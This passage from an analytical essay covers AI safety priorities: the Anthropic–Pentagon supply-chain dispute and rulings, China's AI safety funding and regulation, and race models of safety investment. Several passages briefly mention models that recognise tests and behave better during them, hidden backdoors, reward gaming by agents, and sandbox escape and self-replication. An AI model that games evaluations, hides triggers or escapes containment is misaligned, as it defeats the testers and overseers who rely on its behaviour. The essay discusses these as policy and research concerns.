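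Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the government had never given that label to a domestic company.

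The government later retreated from some of this. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal briefing, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Officials also kept negotiating. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here", a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

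The terms that Anthropic's rivals accepted are less clear. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, so the memo is poor evidence of the layer's quality, but it does suggest that OpenAI attached some conditions to its model. Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days, or by about 8 July. Vendors who signed contracts after that date presumably accepted that language.

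### How the courts ruled

As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, the two designations rest on different laws, so the company had to challenge them in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
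| Result | Anthropic won | The department won, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company could tamper with Claude after deployment, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

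The appeals court read the second law much more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. The majority also decided that Anthropic was banned for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. The conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude "with noble intentions". That was enough under the law, which doesn't require a bad motive.

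The dissenting judge thought it does, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At least one outside critic of the ruling agrees. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

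National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the second designation as binding. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

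### Who decides, and whether the model works

Most of the dispute was about strategic control, since both sides wanted the final say over what the military does with Claude. Under the sorting rule, a contract term that directs how someone uses a model counts as strategic control no matter who insists on it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance therefore counts as strategic control, just as Hegseth's demand does, even if the company meant the ban to protect the public.

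The ban on autonomous weapons is harder to classify. Amodei's stated reason was that Claude might not behave as intended, and keeping an unreliable system away from a dangerous task falls under other safety work. But Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so reliability was not its only reason. An offer to lift the ban once Claude passed an agreed test could have separated the reasons, because a company worried only about reliability should accept it.

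The appeals court's reasoning shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Like the ministry's rented model in the first section, Claude is still aligned if it refuses a task because Anthropic trained it to, but the majority saw that refusal as the risk. A developer that gets better at alignment could therefore worry a buyer like the Pentagon more, unless the developer and buyer agree on the goals.

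The evidence that Claude would refuse an order in wartime is thin. Steptoe reports that the court relied on two incidents. In the first, Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, Anthropic supposedly asserted that a military operation would break its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a deployed model.

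The Pentagon's supporters still have a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the department, complains that operations become uncertain when a vendor of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could sensibly refuse to work that way. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not explain a ban on unrelated business.

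The episode suggests that the department cares more about control than about having the best available model, since Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and ordered its removal three days later. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly adopted Mythos within weeks, and Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of the company. The episode also doesn't show that the department ranks control above alignment, since accepting Anthropic's two limits would not have made Claude more aligned.

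Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $50 million every six months, which is about 0.3% of the revenue it went on to earn in the first half of 2026. When it refused, Anthropic knew that it was also threatened with a far more serious loss, that of other government customers and defence contractors. It plainly cared about the limits, but its refusal isn't evidence of how much it spends on alignment.

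### How company policies changed

In the two years before Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI, the industry had become much more willing to work with the military. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

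Anthropic moved in the same direction. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState, weapons development. xAI showed little sign of reluctance. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the Pentagon's plan to use the company's Grok model on both classified and unclassified networks.

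All these changes gave the military more say over how it uses AI. They are not evidence that the companies did less alignment work, because a company can change its usage policy without retraining a model. Claude Gov, by contrast, does pose an alignment problem. Anthropic built it for national security customers, who need help with some tasks that the commercial version would refuse. The model has to help with those tasks reliably without becoming more permissive elsewhere.

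### Is military testing alignment under another name?

The Pentagon has been more careful in practice than the January strategy suggests, although the strategy is the best evidence for the view that militaries neglect alignment. Before the department approved a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers ran their own evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. The department had also spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support top-secret work.

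"Neglect" is too strong a word for the Pentagon, which has rules for testing and overseeing AI, some of them set from outside its leadership. According to CNAS, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing to check that the weapons act as commanders intend.

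Here, testing and alignment are both meant to produce a machine that does what its operators want. But testing mostly finds faults, and it counts as other safety work under the sorting rule. It contributes to alignment when a developer uses the results to change the model. According to the court record, Anthropic did some of this when it responded to the department's feedback.

Ordinary tests can also miss the faults that matter most. The agent that learned to go right would have passed every trial with the coin at the right-hand end. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would pass too. Military assurance would come much closer to alignment work if testers looked for hidden triggers, checked whether a model could tell it was being tested, and studied why it behaved as it did. Comparing a model's answers with a baseline is a weaker check.

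Michael justified the ban on Anthropic by warning of a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Those are real alignment concerns, but the government has since accepted that they apply no more to Claude than to other models. If the department takes them seriously, it should want the same checks on OpenAI's and xAI's models. It raised them only against a company that had refused its terms, which suggests that it was using them to support its argument about control.

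How the Pentagon meets its 30-day target will show more about its priorities than the argument over one word. If the Barrier Removal Board mainly cuts duplicate paperwork, testers can spend most of the 30 days testing the model. But the Pentagon will struggle to rebut the charge of neglect if the board waives the evaluations themselves.

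## How to judge China's priorities

An observer can judge China's priorities as they would those of the United States, by looking at its spending, institutions, rules and companies, but there is less evidence on each. State media usually summarise what leaders tell one another in private instead of publishing the full text. The bodies that work on AI safety also do other work, so even their full budgets would not show how much they spend on safety. Some of the best recent reporting comes from anonymous sources.

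In an October 2026 study of who pays for AI safety in China, the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle there is a lack of money. It argues that two common but opposite claims about China's leaders miss this. One is that they care little about AI risk and treat talk of catastrophe as Western paranoia or a way to hold China back. The other is that they have recently become serious about the risk.

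### What Xi Jinping has said

Xi spoke about AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, on 25 April 2025. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI" through breakthroughs in theory, advanced chips and software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for laws, technology monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Only one of the summary's six paragraphs on his speech is mainly about risk, while at least three are about building up Chinese AI.

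One paragraph was still more than leaders' earlier texts had contained on the subject. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that for most of the previous five years nobody could tell whether Chinese policymakers shared the worry about extreme risks. A Party document of July 2024 then called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", without describing them. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, rated the April 2025 wording among the most specific in any high-level document.

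Xi went further in July 2026. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a phrase that Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as an escalation. Nine days later he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. He asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the closing lines, which appear in Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), he said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

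Chinese officials use the word "control" in several senses, so it is easy to read too much into it. In his April 2025 speech, Xi wanted "autonomously controllable" chips and software, which is strategic control. A few minutes later he wanted to ensure the "controllability of AI", which could include alignment. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s Chinese officials used "controllable" loosely for the state's hold over the technology. Explicit references to humans losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now use the word for industrial systems too. Xi's line in Shanghai about keeping AI under human control dates from a 2021 ethics document, so he was repeating established policy.

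In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati calls Xi's reference to "loss of control" his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. In January he had raised it with the Politburo, but about future technologies in general. She thinks he probably meant AI systems running amok, but doubts that this amounts to concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. Xiaomeng Lu notes in the same collection that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks, but moved up as Chinese models approached the frontier. She can't say whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

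Xi has at least named the problem, which none of the 103 actions in America's AI Action Plan does. His words may also have practical effects, because Sheehan points out that people throughout the Chinese system cite Xi's phrases when they apply for grants or argue over regulation. A researcher who wants money for alignment can now quote him.

The evidence for China's indifference includes its reaction to Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down. The state-run China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. She seems right, and Washington also rejected Amodei's call. Refusing to slow down is good evidence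 that a government wants to compete, but weaker evidence about its interest in alignment, because it could race and still fund alignment research.

### What the rules require

China has done more than the United States to regulate AI services, and most of its requirements concern content. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke describes the 2023 measures on generative AI as the basis for checks before and after release, with a focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output. A chatbot must pass a provincial review and then a national one before a company can offer it to the public. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the register kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, lists more than 6,000 approved companies.

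The political limits count as strategic control under the sorting rule, but the review also covers harmful material that any government might want to block, and that part counts as other safety work. No published statistics show how much of the review falls into each category.

This system has delayed Chinese companies. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an account of a two-week visit by the podcaster Nathan Labenz, reports that for about six months in 2023 Chinese companies with models ready could not launch them while officials wrote the standards. This was shortly after ChatGPT appeared, when falling behind was a serious risk. The delay shows that Beijing is sometimes willing to slow its own companies down. But the standards were mainly about content, so the delay reflects how much the leadership values political control and order, and is little evidence of concern about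 misalignment.

The July 2026 rules on human-like services deal with another kind of harm. Labenz describes measures against addiction to AI companions and a complete ban on minors using them. These measures count as other safety work, and companies lose customers because of them.

The wording of the main documents shows how rarely they touch the problem that Xi named:

| Rule or document | Main group | What touches loss of control or misalignment |
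|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) and service registration | Strategic control | Little, since the focus is on output |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Other safety work | Lists "flaws in models and algorithms" and "even catastrophic risks" |
| First technical document on emergency response for generative AI | Strategic control and other safety work | Tampering with models, though most of it concerns content |
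| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Other safety work | Nothing in the measures Labenz describes |
| Draft export controls (October 2026) | Strategic control | Escaping from sandboxes (isolated test environments) and self-replication |

Sheehan quotes the list of risks in the framework, which comes from TC260, a national standards committee. He also warns people who work on AI safety against reading much into "emergency response", because the technical document under that name is mostly about content. The draft export controls are the most explicit about dangerous behaviour. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that they would ban the export of AI with a high success rate at escaping sandboxes or copying itself. As Colville describes them, though, the controls would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system.

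Regulators also apply their rules to the service people use, while Western researchers worry about what anyone could do with the underlying model. This difference matters because Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download. Labenz found that officials and researchers seemed comfortable with this, partly because they think the government could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud providers and tracking down unregistered operators. No other government could do that. If they are right, the policy protects order inside China but leaves people elsewhere exposed to the risk.

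### Why independent safety groups have no money

ChinaTalk's study begins with the puzzle of why no Chinese billionaire has funded a whole field of AI safety research. China has 539 billionaires worth a combined $2.2 trillion, and one or two of them could pay for it.

The 2016 Charity Law is part of the reason. It requires charities to register, publish their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 puts charity work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Officials wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief without letting donors build independent political influence. Corruption scandals had also made people wary of giving. In 2023, 37% of donations went to health, 25% to education and about 10% to scientific research. A donor who supports an unusual cause gets less encouragement from the law and takes a greater political risk.

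Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign non-profit has to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting the same share at home. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing would be unlikely to let in large foreign grants even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risk.

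Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the money in China, while individuals gave 67% of it in the United States. A field that depends on a few rich people with unusual convictions therefore has less money to draw on in China.

ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250–600 million a year, which is equal to 0.04–0.11% of all American giving. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their $21 billion, AI safety would get roughly $9–23 million. This calculation is crude because it divides Western donations to AI safety by total American giving, and the figures come from different years. It still suggests that if Chinese donors cared as much about AI safety as Western donors do, they would fund a field about one twenty-seventh the size. ChinaTalk says independent safety work in China has "basically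 no money", so the size of the charitable sector explains most of the gap in dollars, and the law and donors' preferences explain why even the $9–23 million is missing.

Donations also distort comparisons between governments. The West's $250–600 million is 25 to 60 times what Congress allotted to CAISI, the American testing centre, for fiscal 2026. Much of the West's lead in safety research comes from private donors, and the American government deserves credit only for allowing those donations. Anyone judging China's leaders should compare what the Chinese and American governments themselves do.

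### What the state pays for

The largest Chinese safety institutions belong to the government or depend on it, and none of them works mainly on safety. ChinaTalk names four:

- Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and released a safety platform, Shu'an, this year. It also builds the InternLM family of models.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does safety work and trains its own models.
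- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the industry ministry, tests other people's models.
- TC260 writes standards. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai laboratory, chairs its working group on AI safety.

Like OpenAI, these institutions spend only part of their budgets on safety, and there is no public basis for estimating their share. A Chinese equivalent of the American ratio of 1 to 290 therefore can't be calculated yet.

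The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be designed to test frontier models at home. According to ChinaTalk, it is a network of people who already work at Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and other organizations.

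CAICT tests AI models for safety, and in February 2026 it extended its benchmark to frontier risks, AI Safety in China reported. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that the tests have found high risks in Chinese models but that most of the published results are anonymous. Outsiders therefore usually can't find out how a particular company's model did until someone else tests it.

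### Research and services

Technical safety research is growing quickly despite the shortage of independent funding. Labenz, citing Concordia AI's database, reports that Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 50–60 a month by mid-2026. He estimates that English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, so China may be roughly level or several times behind. About one in ten papers in the database comes from the Shanghai laboratory.

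Some of these papers are clearly alignment research. One examines the gap between language models' obedient answers and internal representations that don't reflect that obedience. Others test whether models behave differently when they notice an evaluation, or whether they can copy themselves, which the sorting rule puts under other safety work. Counting papers is as rough a measure here as it is for American companies, but the growth is too large to be an artefact of the method.

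Most of the authors work at universities. A Tsinghua college opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, and its speakers named independent centres in Berkeley and London as models. But a university is a poor substitute for such a centre when a researcher wants to pursue an idea that few others value. According to ChinaTalk, a young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the US government nor any AI company thinks important, while a young person in China needs a professor, a grant and eventually a "real" job, and safety work there tends to be "more of a hobby".

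Companies also fund safety work by selling it as a service. ChinaTalk describes vendors who offer to get a product through the government's filing process, and more formal firms that treat safety as a business in its own right. The demand comes largely from the rules, which require companies to pass a review of their chatbots' answers. Vendors are therefore paid to help with the regulator's priorities, which does little for alignment. If the review began to test for deception or resistance to shutdown, the same firms would presumably sell help with that too.

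### The developers

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, got low overall grades. Their grades by domain are more informative:

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | D |
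| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do best on current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI, and worst on assessing dangerous capabilities. One would expect this of companies that follow the rules and do little beyond them, and the reviewers thought so too. None of the three has published a safety framework, and the institute says their ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation. It did find some work of the companies' own, with Z.ai building safety research into its products and Alibaba Cloud disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

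Labenz accepts that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones, but thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference. But Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests how easily people can get around safeguards, ranks Chinese models below Google's and xAI's too.

Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the Shanghai conference, was more pessimistic. He found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control is "largely absent" from their priorities. Several of his contacts blamed American limits on chips, which they said leave less computing power for tests. This argument suits them because they want the limits lifted, but a company short of chips does give up more when it runs a safety experiment.

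Chinese AI companies showed signs of shifting their priorities in the autumn. ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers, according to The News' *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised the team computing resources comparable to those of the teams that build its frontier models. If it keeps that promise, the share would be unusually large for any company, but OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power is a reason to wait for figures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from gaming their rewards. DeepSeek's project is alignment work, but the company might well have done it for commercial reasons alone, since customers want agents that finish the job.

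### The military

Outsiders know least about the military. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Communist Party removes the boundaries between the state, the armed forces and private companies, and treats advanced AI as a tool for political control and great-power competition. The United States has accused leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. The October draft on exports would also ban exporting frontier agents used by the military, so officials evidently expect the armed forces to have such agents.

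All of this evidence concerns strategic control, but it does not show what tests a Chinese commander demands before using a model, whether anyone can waive them, or how often a system fails. Researchers can answer at least part of those questions about the Pentagon from a leaked or published memo, a court record and a directive on autonomous weapons. Without Chinese equivalents, it would be a mistake to assume either that the army is reckless or that the Party's dislike of things it can't control makes the army careful.

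### Low priority or a different structure?

The lack of independent safety groups is weak evidence of how seriously China's leaders take AI risk, because the laws that leave such groups short of money date from 2016 and apply to every cause. The laws do show that the Party puts its own control of civil society above the benefits of independent research, but it made that choice long before it had to consider misaligned AI.

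The lack of a single powerful safety institute is also weak evidence that China gives AI safety a low priority. Paul Triolo, another visitor to the Shanghai conference, points out that Beijing spreads its work on semiconductors and quantum technology across overlapping institutions too, even though chips are clearly a priority.

Some Chinese companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit but never published the risk frameworks they had promised, which is harder to excuse. Labenz's best guess is that both the companies and the government see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that wrote its own would be overstepping. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call this deference "complete passivity". If Labenz is right, the government's standards should eventually cover what the companies left out, and the TC260 working group is the place to look for them.

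What China requires by law is the best evidence that it gives alignment low priority. The state makes companies submit their services for review before launch, mostly out of concern about the content they might produce. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory, probably the country's most capable evaluator, can demand access to another developer's model before release. The state has the power to require tests for misalignment but so far seems to have used it for other purposes, which charity law and a shortage of donors can't explain.

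AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. That was a considered judgement, close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it came before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese regulator flagged loss of control as a risk in September 2026. In 2023, officials held back a whole industry for half a year over content. If they delayed a model because it deceived its testers, that would be better evidence of their priorities than another speech.

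## What race models predict about safety investment

A chief executive who spends little on safety may not care about it, or may care a lot but fear that a rival will win if the company slows down. Race models help separate these explanations by showing how much safety a self-interested developer would choose under a given amount of competitive pressure. Most look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Their results follow from their assumptions, so they can't show how any real company behaves.

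### The basic race

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

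A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how much a team values strategic control.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when

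s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore still win with a safety level of d/e, or with full safety if its lead is at least e. It has no reason to choose a lower level, which would only make a disaster more likely.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The runner-up would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to draw level, and winning at that level would give it the same payoff as losing (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. This is best read as the most safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake, because when enmity is below 1 the race can also settle at a lower level if the runner-up has cut its safety further than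 it needed to.

Leaders with different levels of enmity can choose the same low safety level. The rule gives safety of 0.2 for a leader who is 0.2 ahead and has enmity of 1, and for one who is 0.08 ahead and has enmity of 0.4. An observer therefore needs some idea of how close the race is before treating a small safety effort as a sign of hostility or indifference.

Enmity can fall without anyone becoming friendlier. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every team to give part of the prize to good causes if it wins. Losing then costs less, because the winner keeps less. If the teams pledge a share τ of the prize, and w measures how much they dislike the donations on the same scale as e, effective enmity becomes

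e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τw).

With e = 1 and w = 0.2, a pledge of half the prize reduces enmity from 1 to 0.56, and a team that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Full safety would require a pledge of 83%. The teams also have to believe the pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random from the range 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

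| | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. When teams have no information, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete, but it hurts the team only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose by cutting safety than it would with fewer rivals.

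"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) also reports a surprising result, that more information raises the risk. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut its own safety effort, while a leader who can't see this takes more care. The paper judged that developers at the time were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public test results have since made it easier to see who is ahead.

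Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and it is unlikely that all five will be weak. If skill matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than partial information. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk when they know both capabilities and a 78% risk when each knows only its own.

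### The safety tax and the price of compute

In the basic race model, chance determines each developer's capability, but real developers gain much of their capability by buying compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster.

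In the model, the number θ (theta) represents the safety tax. When performance rises by 1%, the odds of a safe outcome fall by θ%, so a high θ means that more powerful systems are much harder to make safe. Using 1% more compute for safety raises the odds of a safe outcome by α%, and using 1% more for performance raises performance by β%.

If a developer doubles its compute and keeps the same split, the odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80% chance of safety. Doubling compute raises the chance to about 83% if θ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if θ is 1, and lowers it to about 77% if θ is 1.5.

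Cheaper compute can also change how developers split their effort, and Jensen and colleagues find that the direction depends on the same threshold. For identical developers, cheaper compute raises safety when θ is below α/β and lowers it when θ is above. One sentence in their introduction states the reverse, but their formal claim and algebra both support the version given here. A government that subsidises data centres could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on the value of θ, which nobody has measured well. They cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as models grow, but this is only weak evidence about θ for much more capable systems.

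Subsidizing compute for only one developer has more complicated effects. If θ is high, subsidizing the weaker developer leads to less safety than subsidizing the stronger one, because evenly matched rivals cut corners to beat each other. Subsidizing the stronger developer gives it a lead, part of which it can use to invest in safety. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, though, no subsidy is better than subsidizing either developer.

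If θ is low, helping the weaker developer can be better, because both developers are then willing to spend on safety and widening the gap between them would push the weaker one to spend less on it. This matters most when any developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the stronger developer is better unless θ is below −1.

An enormous subsidy to one developer brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has compute to spare for safety. This result depends on the developer wanting only to beat its rivals. A developer that also valued better performance for its own sake might keep spending compute on performance.

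Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a careful company reliably makes AI safer only if the company thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the company is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often lowers safety. This matters for someone in Karnofsky's "competition" frame, who might hope to make AI safer by speeding up a careful company. When Jensen and colleagues instead measure carefulness by how bad a developer expects a disaster to be, they find that it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. A lead reduces the pressure on that developer to cut safety, while the careful one won't cut safety much to keep up. All of these findings are patterns from solving the model for many combinations of numbers, and they have not been proved to hold in general.

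### When rivals can respond

A real developer can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 working paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to.

At any moment, each firm can choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. On that reading, pacing means waiting for alignment to catch up. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The rate of disaster stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. The firms don't choose how much to spend on alignment, so the model predicts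 their speed but not their safety budgets.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of rising with the threshold, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress reduces its profits either way. These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three regions. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

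| Hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two amounts | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at every stage |

(The hazard in the table is an average of sorts, the constant rate that would be as bad for a firm as the changing rate it would face in a race.)

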